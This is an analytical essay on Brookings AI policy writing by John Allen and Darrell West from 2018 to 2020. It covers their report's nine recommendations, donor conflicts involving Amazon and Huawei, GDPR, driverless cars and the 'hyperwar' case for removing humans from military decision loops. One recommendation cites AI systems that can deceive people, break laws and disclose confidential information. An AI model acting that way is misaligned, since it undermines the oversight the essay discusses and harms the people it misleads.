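# John Allen and Darrell West's AI policy writing at Brookings, 2018 to 2020

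## The authors, their funders and US AI policy in early 2018

Darrell M. West and John R. Allen wrote a report and a book on artificial intelligence (AI) policy while they held senior posts at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. The report, *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world* (West and Allen, 2018), surveys the uses of AI from banking to war and makes nine recommendations to American policymakers. The book, *Turning Point* (West and Allen, 2020), covers the subject at greater length. Both came out before ChatGPT brought large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to write and converse) into everyday use in late 2022. They show how a leading think tank explained AI to officials when few people outside the field knew much about it. The report opens with a 2017 survey of 1,500 senior American business leaders, of whom only 17 percent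 said they were familiar with AI.

It is harder to tell how many officials read the report. At the end of the year, Brookings (2018) listed it first among ten things learned from the institution's research. But in a separate ranking of the ten most popular pieces on its website, Brookings (2018) put an essay on Kim Jong-un first and did not include the AI report. Brookings did promote the report. West's own list of publications, *Brookings Reports by Darrell M. West*, includes Chinese and Arabic versions. In June 2018 Allen and West moderated panels at a public event, recorded in Brookings' *The Dawn of a New Era* (2018). Allen's panel included the head of cyber security research at the Department of Homeland Security.

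### The authors and their institution

Brookings has worked on public policy for over a century, according to its *2019 Annual Report* (2019), and it depends on gifts and grants. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks the funding of advocacy groups, puts Brookings' 2019 revenue at over $102 million, including more than $78 million from donations.

West is a political scientist who held a chair in political science and public policy at Brown University and directed a policy centre there before joining Brookings, according to the biography in weshape.tech's *Turning Point* (2020). At Brookings he ran the Governance Studies programme as a vice president and founded the Center for Technology Innovation. He wrote about mobile phones, health records, online education and driverless cars long before AI became his main subject. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence will disrupt the future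 of work* summarises the argument of his 2018 book, *The Future of Work: Robots, AI, and Automation*, that society should rethink what counts as work and prepare people for dislocation. Parts of the report published on 24 April 2018 come from that book, and parts of the report's transport section come from a 2016 study of driverless cars. The next day West testified to the Joint Economic Committee of Congress in *How the Innovation Economy Leads to Growth* (West, 2018).

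Allen, a four-star Marine general, commanded NATO and American forces in Afghanistan from July 2011 to February 2013 and served as President Obama's envoy to the coalition against the Islamic State in 2014 and 2015. He became president of Brookings in November 2017, a few months after he and Amir Husain published an article on "hyperwar", their term for war fought at machine speed. He resigned in June 2022 during a federal investigation into whether he had secretly lobbied for Qatar. The Justice Department closed the investigation in January 2023 without charges.

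### What "AI" meant in 2018

Machine learning is software that finds patterns in data instead of following prewritten rules. West and Allen illustrate it with Merantix, a German company whose software looks for lymph nodes in CT scans. Specialists first label images of normal and irregular nodes. The program adjusts itself until its results match the labels, and it can then sort unlabelled scans. The attraction was cost, since a radiologist who reads four images an hour and charges $100 an hour would need 2,500 hours, and $250,000, to read 10,000 images.

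Software like this is narrow AI, which does specific tasks. General AI, which nobody had built in 2018, would match human ability across most tasks. West and Allen do not use this distinction in the report. The applications they describe, such as fraud detection, medical imaging and collision avoidance, are narrow, but a newcomer could easily take their definitions to mean general AI. They borrow a description of AI as machines that respond as people would, given the human capacity for "contemplation, judgment and intention", and they call AI systems intentional, intelligent and adaptive. In the first chapter of the book, they regret that AI has no uniform definition and that films have taught people to expect machines that gain humanlike intelligence and go rogue.

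West and Allen write in the report that machine learning requires only data robust enough for algorithms to find useful patterns. This makes it sound easier than it was, as much of the trouble with AI in 2018 began with the data. Algorithmic bias means systematically unfair results for some groups, often because the data are unrepresentative or record past discrimination. Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, whom West and Allen quote, gave face recognition as an example of unrepresentative data, since a program trained mostly on white faces does badly on others. If a bank refused Black applicants for decades, software trained on its decisions will learn to refuse them too.

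West and Allen's first example of bias is a Harvard Business School study of Airbnb, which found that hosts accepted would-be guests with African American-sounding names about 16 percent less often than those with white-sounding names. It is an odd example because, although the discrimination happened on a digital platform, it came from the hosts and didn't require an algorithm to learn anything. The slip matters a little, because prejudiced hosts and badly trained programs need different remedies.

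A black box is a system that reaches decisions in a way nobody can readily inspect or explain. A program that has learned from examples may contain no readable rules, only many numbers adjusted during training, and its designers may struggle to say why it turned down a particular loan. Commercial secrecy can also hide a system's workings, even when an engineer inside the company could explain them. This makes bias harder to deal with, because a rejected applicant who cannot learn the reason for a decision will find it hard to show that the reason was unfair.

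### The policy setting

The White House published two reports on AI in the last months of the Obama administration, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2016 and *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* that December. West and Allen cite both. By the time they wrote, much of the urgency in Washington came from China. In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a plan to build a domestic AI industry worth almost $150 billion by 2030.

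West and Allen use the $150 billion figure in two different senses. In their section on national security, they quote it as the intended size of the industry. Earlier in the report, they describe a national goal of "investing $150 billion in AI", which turns a target for output into a spending pledge. Only the figure for the industry's size matches the words they quote from coverage of the plan. The mistake made the Chinese challenge look larger to the officials they were writing for.

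The Pentagon's Project Maven was already using AI to sift through video and other data from American surveillance. The software, another example of narrow AI, alerted human analysts to patterns or suspicious activity, and the analysts made the final judgements.

The report also mentions two events in the news that spring. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Uber and several carmakers suspended their tests. West and Allen favoured giving researchers wider access to data, but they cite the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook data as a warning about how researchers might misuse that access.

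### Amazon and Allen's board seats

Amazon paid for at least part of the April 2018 report. A note at the end acknowledges the company's support and states that the conclusions are the authors' own. It also discloses that Allen sat on the board of directors of SparkCognition, an AI company, and the board of advisers of Amida Technology, both of which "work in fields discussed in this piece".

The note gives no sum for Amazon's support, but Brookings publishes its donors in bands by amount, partly to comply with a House of Representatives disclosure rule that applies when its scholars testify. The table below shows the bands for three technology companies and one large arms manufacturer, taken from Brookings (2018), Brookings (2019) and Brookings (2020). The middle column covers only half a year.

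| Donor | Fiscal 2018 | July–December 2018 | Fiscal 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50,000–99,999 | not listed | $100,000–249,999 |
| Google | $100,000–249,999 | $100,000–249,999 | $250,000–499,999 |
| Facebook | $100,000–249,999 | $25,000–49,999 | $250,000–499,999 |
| Northrop Grumman | $100,000–249,999 | $250,000–499,999 | $250,000–499,999 |

If Amazon paid for the report in the fiscal year it appeared, it paid less than $100,000, and Google and Facebook were both giving Brookings more at the time. Amazon's giving has since grown to between $500,000 and $999,999 for the year to June 2025, according to Brookings' *Honor Roll* (2026).

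Amazon had an obvious interest in how Washington regulated AI, but it is much harder to show that this interest changed anything West and Allen wrote. They do not discuss the company or its products. Their argument against regulating individual algorithms would suit any large technology firm, but they also want anti-discrimination law extended to digital platforms, and they criticise Airbnb for making its users give up the right to sue. A recommendation that pleases a donor is weak evidence of influence, because West and Allen may have held the view before the donation.

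Allen's board seats are most relevant to a passage on cyber defence. West and Allen recommend a move to "cloud-based, cognitive AI platforms" that can recognise previously unseen malicious code, and they write that this is how "certain key U.S.-based systems" stopped the WannaCry and Petya attacks of 2017. They name no product and cite no source for the claim, which is among the report's more confident and least supported. The disclosure omits the fields SparkCognition and Amida worked in, so a reader could learn that Allen had an interest somewhere in the report, but not whether he had one in this claim.

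### Huawei and the safe-cities report

In January 2019 Brookings faced criticism over another donor, the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, which many people considered a security threat. Funabashi (2019), chairman of a think tank in Tokyo, wrote that Brookings was "under scrutiny" for taking six-figure donations from the company. His column in The Jordan Times, *The think tank dilemma*, was mostly about the pressures on think tanks in general. He did not allege that Huawei's money had altered any finding at Brookings, and he quoted no reply from the institution.

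Huawei funded some of West's work. *Benefits and Best Practices of Safe City Innovation* (West and Bernstein, 2017) states near the front that "support for this publication was generously provided by Huawei". West and Bernstein scored 17 cities on their use of technology for public safety, from Singapore with the maximum of 120 points to Abuja with 68, and urged cities to spend more on digital infrastructure. Brookings released the report at a Huawei event in Kuala Lumpur on 9 November 2017. Huawei's press release, *Brookings Institution releases report ranking global cities on public safety innovation* (2017), quotes West on why city leaders must overcome obstacles such as poor funding and privacy concerns. It describes Brookings as independent and does not mention that Huawei had paid for the research. Allen had been president of Brookings for three days when the report was released, and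 he did not co-write it.

This interest is disclosed, like Amazon's, but the sourcing in the safe-cities report is more troubling. West and Bernstein recommend integrated command centres, which bring video, voice and data together for the police over broadband radio networks. They support the idea with success stories from Lijiang in China and Nairobi in Kenya, neither of which is among the 17 cities they scored. In Lijiang, they report, accidents fell by 50 percent and emergency response became 30 percent more efficient. They credit the accounts to "a research report" and to "analysts", but the links lead to a Huawei brochure of success stories about its own eLTE radio equipment. A forecast for the growth of the safe-city market, again credited to "analysts", appears to rest on a Huawei publication too.

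Elsewhere, West and Bernstein name Huawei as the source of a figure on digital connectivity, so they were not hiding the company throughout. But their table of firms that supply public safety technology lists Accenture, Hitachi, Panasonic and others, but not Huawei. Even readers who had seen the acknowledgement at the front would have had to follow the links to discover that the evidence for buying the kind of system the funder sold was the funder's own marketing.

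*Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, checked Huawei's marketing claims. Huawei claimed that crime fell by 46 percent in 2015 in the parts of Kenya its systems covered. Kenya's police reported a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa, the two cities that had the equipment. West and Bernstein did not repeat the 46 percent figure, though they did write that the Nairobi system had made policing more efficient.

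A Brookings report used a funder's promotional material as if it were independent research, which is a fault whatever the motive. This does not establish that Huawei dictated a conclusion, or that West and Bernstein would have advised cities differently without its money.

The sums are less clear. Huawei is not on the donor list for fiscal 2018 or the one for the second half of 2018, which a payment before July 2017 would explain. Corporations cannot give anonymously under Brookings' *Donor guidelines*.

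The same guidelines prohibit proprietary research and gifts from donors who seek to compromise research. Brookings had similar rules when the safe-cities report came out. Its *2017 Annual Report* (2017) describes revised conflict-of-interest rules and compulsory training on independence for all staff. In a current statement on foreign money, Brookings says it receives nothing from the Chinese government, but this does not answer a question about a Chinese company. In 2016 the New York Times accused Brookings of promoting the interests of corporate donors. Brookings replied, in a statement that Fortune (2016) printed, that the reporters had cherry-picked phrases from internal documents, and that the line between research and lobbying was "always clear, hard, and recognized" by its scholars and donors. That dispute concerned its work on cities, not Huawei, but the line between research and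 lobbying is not clear on page 17 of the safe-cities report.

The April 2018 report names Amazon as its supporter and does not mention Huawei. It also criticizes the connection of cameras to police databases in China. Six months after the safe-cities report presented Lijiang's video network as a success, West and Allen described how Chinese police were merging video with shopping, travel and social media records, and concluded that China had become "the world's leading AI-powered surveillance state".

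## The April 2018 report and its nine recommendations

West and Allen define AI by three qualities. A system has intentionality if it makes decisions, often from live data, while a passive machine can only give predetermined responses. It has intelligence if it finds trends in data, usually with machine learning, and adaptability if it keeps learning as it makes decisions. Their example of adaptability is a fleet of cars that learn from one another's experiences on the road.

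The report's definition describes how AI looked to an outsider in 2018, but it is a poor test of what counts as AI. Many programs stop learning once engineers deploy them, and one of the report's finance examples, a stock exchange where computers match buy and sell orders, needs no learning at all. "Intentionality" is the most misleading of the terms, because a program that sorts CT scans has no aims of its own and looks for whatever its designers chose. The definition also leaves out how often a system is wrong, which an official who has to buy or regulate one would want to know first.

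U.S. Congress' *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017), a bill that West and Allen support later in the report, offered a better model. It distinguishes between narrow and general AI, which the report does not, and calls general AI a "notional future" system.

### Arguing from examples

Much of the report consists of examples from finance, security, health care, criminal justice, transport and city government. In the simplest example, radiologists would charge $250,000 to read 10,000 images, but West and Allen give neither a price nor an error rate for software that would do the same work. If training the software takes 10,000 labelled images, the labels also cost $250,000 at the same rates, so the software pays off only when hospitals use it on many more scans.

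They add that only a few patients are likely to test positive. This makes errors more troublesome, although they seem to treat it as making the job easier. Suppose that 1 percent of 10,000 patients are ill, and that the program is right 95 percent of the time for both the ill and the healthy. It finds 95 of the 100 ill patients, misses five, and raises 495 false alarms among the 9,900 healthy ones. A radiologist who checks all 590 flagged scans, at four an hour, needs about 148 hours and charges $14,750. The hospital still saves a lot of money, but most of the alarms are false, and someone has to take responsibility for the five missed patients.

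Chicago's "Strategic Subject List" is a harder case. The software scored 400,000 people from 0 to 500 on their risk of committing violence, using their age, arrests, gang affiliation and history as victims. Analysts who studied the data found that youth was a strong predictor and gang affiliation a very weak one. West and Allen quote Caleb Watney of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, in favour of such tools. He cites a simulation in which machine learning cut crime by up to 24.8 percent, or jail populations by up to 42 percent. That simulation came from research on bail, where a judge decides whom to hold before trial, so it is weak evidence for a list that police use to decide whom to watch.

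Critics called the list "a secret system to punish citizens for crimes they haven't yet committed". They said police had used the scores for large-scale roundups, and feared that the list unfairly targeted people of colour and had done nothing to stop Chicago's murders. West and Allen report these objections without weighing them, then turn to China, where deployment was moving faster. They could have used a 2016 evaluation by the RAND Corporation, which found that people on an early version of the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people not on it, but more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Chicago's police stopped using the list in 2019.

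An example like this can show that a use of AI exists, but the report seldom gives the evidence needed to judge whether it works or whether the police or a hospital should adopt it.

### The recommendations

West and Allen end with nine recommendations.

| Recommendation | Their reason |
|---|---|
| Give researchers wider access to data while protecting privacy | AI systems need data to learn from, and companies keep most of it to themselves |
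| Spend more public money on unclassified AI research | The United States spends less than China, and the returns are large |
| Promote digital education and train an AI workforce | The country is short of data scientists, engineers and coders, and workers will also need critical reasoning |
| Create a federal AI advisory committee | Officials need advice on bias, jobs, privacy and competitiveness |
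| Work with state and local officials | Cities already use algorithms to place firehouses and assign pupils to schools |
| Regulate broad objectives more than specific algorithms | Rules for individual algorithms would limit innovation |
| Take bias complaints seriously | Old data can carry past discrimination into new decisions |
| Keep mechanisms for human oversight and control | AI systems can deceive people, break laws and disclose confidential information |
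| Penalise malicious uses and promote cybersecurity | The same tools can serve good and bad ends |

Few of the recommendations are specific enough for an official to act on. West and Allen do not say how much to spend on research or which agency should handle complaints of bias. Their advice on human oversight concerns civilian systems, although the report has a passage on war. On education, they cite existing government efforts, such as the National Science Foundation's funding of 6,500 graduate students in computing in 2017. The federal government has continued to add programmes of this kind. In April 2025, President Trump created a task force on AI education, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026).

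### Data for researchers

West and Allen wanted a national data strategy and offered several models for it. Facebook had agreed to let the Stanford economist Raj Chetty study inequality with its data, provided that his researchers passed background checks and worked only from secured sites. Google published aggregate search trends, and Twitter let outsiders retrieve tweets through its programming interface. The National Cancer Institute allowed certified researchers to query health records with the patients' identities removed. West and Allen suggested that cities could combine their traffic and transit records with data from ride-hailing companies.

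The corporate examples depend on access that a company can withdraw, as Twitter did in 2023 when it ended free access to its interface. The cancer institute's arrangement is a more reliable model because a public body sets the terms.

West and Allen were also somewhat unclear about which data mattered. They counted it as a substantial American advantage that the United States ranked eighth for data openness and China 93rd. West repeated the ranking to Congress the next day, but he also warned that China could advance quickly by merging video surveillance with financial and travel records. Data that anyone can use is a different asset from data that a state can assemble for itself, and a country can have a lot of one without having much of the other. Developers trained the language models of the 2020s largely on text they had collected from the public web.

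The National AI Research Resource is the closest thing to what West and Allen proposed. According to the House Science Committee, the National Science Foundation launched a pilot of it in 2024 to give researchers and teachers data sets and computing power. West and Allen had asked only for data, but academics also lacked the chips to use it. A bill to give the resource a permanent basis in law passed the committee in 2024, and its sponsors had to reintroduce it in 2025. As of January 2026, the resource still had no permanent basis in law.

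### Money for research

The report's figure of $1.1 billion for federal spending on unclassified AI research comes from OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman's testimony to a Senate subcommittee in November 2016. Tech.co's *The U.S. Government Wants to Supercharge A.I. Research and Development* dates the same amount to 2015, so it was already old when he testified. A few weeks after the report came out, the White House said this spending had risen by 40 percent since 2015, which would bring it to about $1.5 billion.

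West and Allen say that China was spending far more but do not say how much. In Congress the next day, West compared the $1.1 billion, one year of American government research spending, with the report's mistaken $150 billion pledge, which was actually the target size of a whole Chinese industry. His source for the promise that extra spending would "pay for itself many times over" was testimony by Amir Khosrowshahi of Intel, which sells AI chips. West made a better argument in the same statement, that companies cut research when the economy weakens, so a country that leaves research to them makes long-term work depend on the business cycle.

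Federal spending on AI research did grow. AIwire (2019) reported the first agency-by-agency count, which came to $973.5 million without the Pentagon. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, now publishes the totals, which were $3.12 billion for fiscal 2023 and $2.98 billion for fiscal 2024. For fiscal 2026 the Trump administration requested $2.8 billion, according to NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), though Congress decides the final sums. Under that request, funding for research mainly about AI would fall from $549 million to $412 million at the National Science Foundation, and from $289 million to $172 million at the National Institutes of Health.

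Spending has risen from the report's starting point of $1.1 billion, but comparing that figure with the later $2.8 billion doesn't give the exact increase, because agencies changed what they count as AI. NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* warns that its figures are comparable only with one another. The increase is also small compared with the $32 billion a year by 2026, outside defence, that the National Security Commission on AI, set up by Congress, called for in 2021.

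West had warned that the American economy would perform worse if the country fell behind in AI. The United States stayed ahead largely because of private money. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2024) attributes the American advantage to companies with large research budgets, such as OpenAI and Google, but also describes the Chinese government as trying hard to close the gap with public funds.

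### The advisory committee

West and Allen's most concrete proposal concerned the FUTURE of AI Act. The bill would have the commerce secretary appoint 19 voting members to an advisory committee: five academics, six people from industry, six from civil society and two from labour organisations. The committee would have 540 days from enactment to report, and the secretary another 90 to send Congress recommendations. West and Allen called the bill "a step in the right direction" but wanted the 540 days cut to 180, because they thought the field was moving too fast to wait nearly two years.

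Allen and West were right to be impatient, but 180 days was not realistic. The period would start when the bill became law, before the committee had any members, and the secretary had to consult four congressional leaders before choosing them. The bill required only two in-person meetings a year, so the members might have met face to face once before reporting on a dozen subjects, including jobs, privacy and how to eliminate bias.

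The bill did not pass. ProPublica's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* shows no House action after a referral to a subcommittee in May 2018, and LegiScan (2017) lists the Senate version as dead. Congress revived the idea in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 and provided for a standing National AI Advisory Committee. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*, the department named the first 27 members in April 2022, about nine months after a 180-day deadline would have passed.

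That committee still formally exists. In January 2025 it approved a draft report with ten priorities for President Trump's second term, according to MeriTalk's *Fed AI Committee Offers Recommendations for Trump*. By July 2026 it had no meetings scheduled, and NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* told readers to email for a list of members. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip Defying Agency Advice* says that agencies cannot close many of the boards that Congress created, but that numerous boards have stopped meeting or have no members left.

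In October 2026 the White House turned to a different kind of body, a new task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, wrote that it had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. This is faster than West and Allen had asked for, but in 2018 they also supported a committee with guaranteed seats for labour and civil liberties groups.

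### Black boxes and European law

The most contentious recommendation is that governments should set broad objectives for AI and leave individual algorithms alone, a view West and Allen softened in their 2020 book. In the report, they object to officials "trying to crack open the 'black boxes'" because they think this would limit innovation. Their cautionary example is Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect a month after the report came out.

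Allen and West quote a description of the GDPR as a ban on "any automated decision that 'significantly affects' EU citizens", including techniques that evaluate a person's health, reliability, location or movements. For this passage they cite newspaper and magazine articles, not the regulation itself, which is narrower. Article 22 concerns decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It allows these if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If one of these conditions is met, a bank may let software reject a loan application, provided the applicant can contest the decision and have a person review it. The list of personal traits comes from the GDPR's definition of profiling, which the regulation restricts but does not ban.

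This misreading leads West and Allen to a worse one about cars. Because the list includes "location, or movements", and a driverless car has to track both to navigate, they conclude that a strict reading would make such cars very hard to build in Europe. But profiling means evaluating a person, which a car doesn't do when it works out which lane it is in. Their discussion of mapping is sounder, since cameras on cars record faces and number plates, which are personal data, and European regulators had already fined technology firms over data collection.

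West and Allen also write that the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of how an algorithm reached its result. Lawyers disputed this in 2018, because the regulation mentions an explanation of a decision only in its preamble, while the binding articles refer to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice supported their reading, ruling that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

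West and Allen warn against opening black boxes, but in discussing bias they write that "more transparency is needed in how AI systems operate". They quote Andrew Burt of Immuta, a data company, who thinks that progress will depend on how well data scientists can explain what their models do. The two positions can be reconciled, because a regulator can require a lender to publish its approval rates by race, and can test the software with matched applications, without reading any code. The Harvard study of Airbnb found discrimination this way, by comparing how hosts treated guests with different names. The government sets equal treatment as the objective, and the company has to show that it meets it.

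This works until a test turns up a disparity. Then somebody has to find out why, which may mean examining the training data and the model, and the company will have strong reasons to refuse. A workable rule would leave most algorithms alone but give investigators a right to examine them when results are suspicious or a person contests a decision. West and Allen do not make this distinction. Doing so would have removed much of their complaint about the GDPR, because a right to contest a decision and hear the reasons for it is close to what they ask for in their recommendation on bias.

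New York City is an example of what can happen when investigators have no such right. A city council bill would originally have opened the source code of the city's algorithms to the public and required simulations with real data. After criticism, Councilman James Vacca replaced both requirements with a task force. Officials feared that companies would refuse to work with the city if they had to reveal their code. West and Allen also cite the legal researcher Julia Powles, who thought the new version was too weak, but they leave the outcome open.

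Powles was right to worry. The task force reported in November 2019 without ever receiving a full list of the automated systems that city agencies used, and several members complained about this in public. Its recommendations dealt mostly with how the city should organise future oversight, and the mayor created a post for an algorithms officer. Even without source code, the members could have done better if they had been given a list of the systems, with each one's purpose and test results.

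### Driverless cars

West and Allen forecast that fully autonomous driving would "stagnate in Europe" if regulators interpreted the GDPR stringently. Two years later, at a webinar recorded in Brookings' *Why the World Is at a Turning Point with Artificial Intelligence* (2020), West made a more careful forecast about the market as a whole. He admitted that progress had been slower than people expected and did not think driverless cars would reach consumers within the next few years. He expected to see them first in ride-hailing, taxis and long-distance trucking.

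West got the order right. By the end of 2025 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was selling driverless rides in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Aurora, which automates trucks, began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. West was less accurate about the companies. He had named Uber and Lyft as the ones to watch, but Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora four months after the webinar. Uber now offers other companies' driverless cars through its app.

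Europe did fall behind. At the end of 2025 it had trials but no driverless taxi service on the American scale. However, the GDPR is a doubtful explanation. Germany passed a law in 2021 that allows driverless vehicles in approved areas, even though the GDPR was already in force. In October 2025 Waymo chose London for its European service, although Britain has kept nearly the same data law. Vehicle approval rules and the greater wealth of American technology companies could explain the gap just as well.

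### Who used the report

West was the first to use the report, in testimony to Congress a day after its publication. The testimony cites the report twice, on the importance of AI and on ways to improve access to data, and most of its section on data follows the report closely.

The Brookings event that June included several people with a stake in the recommendations. Brookings listed Representative John Delaney on the same panel as Powles. Delaney had introduced the FUTURE of AI Act in the House four months before the report appeared, so he influenced Allen and West rather than the reverse. Khosrowshahi of Intel was on West's panel, with speakers from Microsoft and IBM.

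The Business Roundtable, which represents the chief executives of large American companies, cited the report twice in comments to NIST, the federal standards agency, to explain what AI is and to list benefits such as safer and more efficient cities. The group's own policy requests, including open government data and fewer regulatory hurdles, overlap with West and Allen's, but it did not cite the report to support any of them.

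## Hyperwar and human control of AI, 2017 to 2026

Allen and Amir Husain published "On Hyperwar" in the naval magazine *Proceedings* in July 2017. Husain ran the AI company SparkCognition, and Allen sat on its board. They used "hyperwar" to mean war fought so fast with AI that human decisions become a handicap. They considered the change as significant as those brought by cavalry, the rifled musket and Blitzkrieg, according to C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), which includes an interview with Husain. Allen used the idea again in the April 2018 report, a second article with Husain that August, and the defence chapter of the 2020 book.

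The word "hyperwar" is older than "On Hyperwar", although West and Allen write in the report that "a new term has been coined" for war at this speed. Husain and Allen acknowledge in *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting* that people used it in the Second World War for a conflict with many theatres at once. After the Gulf War of 1991, American air-power theorists gave it a meaning closer to Allen's. Szafranski (1995), in *Parallel War and Hyperwar*, describes their theory that aircraft would hit an enemy's leaders, infrastructure and forces almost simultaneously, and that the shock would prevent recovery. Szafranski, an Air Force colonel, published a version of the essay in *Proceedings* 22 years before "On Hyperwar" appeared there. Allen and Husain added the idea that machines would make the decisions, and they define hyperwar as conflict in which human decision-making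 is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop.

### The argument from speed

Allen's argument begins with the claim that the side that completes the OODA loop faster has the advantage in war. The loop is the cycle of observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting that a commander repeats in combat. In Brookings' *Will artificial intelligence lead to utopia or dystopia?* (2020), a podcast interview with Allen and West, Allen calls war "a time competitive process" that the quicker side generally wins, often regardless of the size of its army.

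AI can shorten every stage of the decision loop. Software can sift sensor data in near real time, offer the commander a few workable plans and coordinate many weapons at once. The slowest step is then waiting for a person to approve the attack. A side that requires this approval, known as keeping a human in the loop, fights at a disadvantage against a side that does not. West and Allen thought China and Russia were much less troubled than America by the ethics of letting machines attack without approval. They wrote that where Western countries placed humans in the loop would "ultimately dictate" their ability to compete.

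Suppose one side's machines complete the loop in 10 seconds. The other side has identical machines, but an officer needs 90 seconds to approve each strike. Its loop therefore takes 100 seconds, and the first side can fire ten times in the time the second takes to fire once.

The handicap depends heavily on what the officer has to approve. If one approval covers ten strikes, the slower side needs 190 seconds for all ten, or 19 seconds each, and most of its disadvantage disappears. But when a missile is seconds away from a ship, nobody has time to approve anything. The US Navy has accepted automation in that case since 1980, when its ships began carrying the Phalanx gun, which can detect and shoot at incoming missiles automatically.

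Husain and Allen imagine people giving something close to a single approval for a whole campaign. People would provide "broad, high-level inputs", and machines would make thousands of decisions without further guidance. Software is easy to copy, so an army could have as many decision-makers as it wanted, and they would not get tired. To show that tiredness matters, Husain and Allen cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on judges who rule wrongly when short of glucose. This evidence is weak. It comes from a study of Israeli parole boards, and critics soon pointed out that prisoners without lawyers tended to be heard last before each meal break, which could explain why the boards refused more prisoners at those times. Their point about drones is better, because an enemy can jam the link to a remote pilot, while an autonomous drone can keep operating without it.

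In their August 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Allen and Husain applied the idea of hyperwar to the balance of power. They expected population to matter less, so that small, rich countries could project force using fleets with very few crew. They also expected insurgents to add AI to cheap commercial drones. States with large stocks of old equipment, they argued, could modernise it at little cost, as China was doing by turning fighters from the 1950s and 1960s into drones.

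The article also contains a serious objection to autonomous weapons. A government that loses only machines may find war easier to justify, and its enemies may escalate in response. Allen and Husain answer that the benefits of a tighter OODA loop are too large to ignore. They may be right about what armies will do, but that doesn't make the wars less likely.

### What speed cannot fix

Speed helps a side only if it has observed the right thing and judged it correctly. Suppose 5 percent of the strikes in the example hit civilian vehicles that the machines mistook for targets. At one strike every 10 seconds, the machines make 360 strikes in an hour, 18 of them on civilian vehicles. If the officer has to approve each strike, they make 36, about two of them on civilian vehicles, even if the officer never catches a mistake. The faster side therefore does far more damage before anyone works out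 what has gone wrong.

Szafranski made a similar complaint about the hyperwar of the 1990s, which he thought relied on "the chimera of accurate knowledge". An enemy under attack adapts by hiding, dispersing and mixing military equipment with civilian equipment. The vessels that ferment beer can also make biological weapons, and a faster bomber does not help anyone tell what they are being used for. He thought the theory worked best against industrial states and poorly against insurgents.

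Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay developed the point about judgement in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They argue that as AI makes prediction easier, its complements become more valuable, namely good data and human judgement about what to aim for and what to risk. Enemies will therefore try to corrupt the data and confuse the people, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expected friction and uncertainty more than rapid robotic wars. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* draws on the Marine Corps' manual for a related warning that "a military decision is not merely a mathematical computation."

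Allen, a Marine for most of his career, seems to agree. In *It is time to negotiate global treaties on artificial intelligence*, an article published after the book, he and West argue that judgement and wisdom "cannot be automated". This is close to a reply to the critics, but it concedes their point. If machines cannot supply judgement, a loop without people is faster partly because it leaves judgement out.

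A second group of critics worries that machine speed could start or widen a war that nobody wanted. In *Hyperwar*, an extract from the book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre describes a "singularity" in which fighting moves too fast for people to follow. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has compared this danger to automated share trading. In May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points within minutes, partly because of automated selling. Exchanges can halt trading in a crash, whereas no equivalent authority can stop a war. In their 2018 section on finance, West and Allen mention high-speed trading only for its efficiency.

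The evidence on escalation is thin. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation reported a single war game, with invented future weapons, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* also draws on games to argue that pursuing speed makes forces brittle and undermines trust.

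But Allen's evidence for the advantages of speed is no stronger. At the August 2020 webinar he said that the side that decides and acts faster typically prevails, and added, "It just does." The Blitzkrieg of 1940 supports his claim, but in Afghanistan the Taliban eventually won against the much faster side, which Allen had commanded.

### The law of armed conflict and arms control

Allen's legal argument for human control conflicts with his argument about speed. The law of armed conflict requires a commander to judge whether force is necessary, to tell combatants from civilians, and to use only proportionate force. "We are nowhere near an algorithm that can do that," he said at the webinar Brookings recorded. Until one existed, the United States would need a person involved in lethal decisions, but he expected many of its opponents not to require one. If both arguments are right, the side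 that obeys the law will usually lose.

He proposed two ways to ease this problem. In the podcast he put a "firewall" between combat and other military work, such as supply, medicine and maintenance. An aircraft could detect a failing part in flight, so mechanics would have the right spares and manual pages ready when it landed. That would save hours without affecting any decision to kill. In combat, AI would gather intelligence and propose plans, and officers whom the military had selected and trained early in their careers would make the decisions.

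The training is the weak point. Allen wanted officers to be "comfortable making these quick decisions and accepting these courses of action". An officer trained to accept the machine's plans quickly is formally in the loop, but may add little of the legal judgement that justified having an officer there.

At the webinar, Allen also hoped that the United States could one day negotiate limits on military AI with China and Russia, as countries with opposed values had done for chemical weapons. In their later article, he and West propose that people make the ultimate decisions on missile launches, drone attacks and large military operations, and that countries keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Countries would also agree to publish more about how they test AI weapons, to accept periodic inspections, and not to attack power grids, hospitals or financial networks without provocation.

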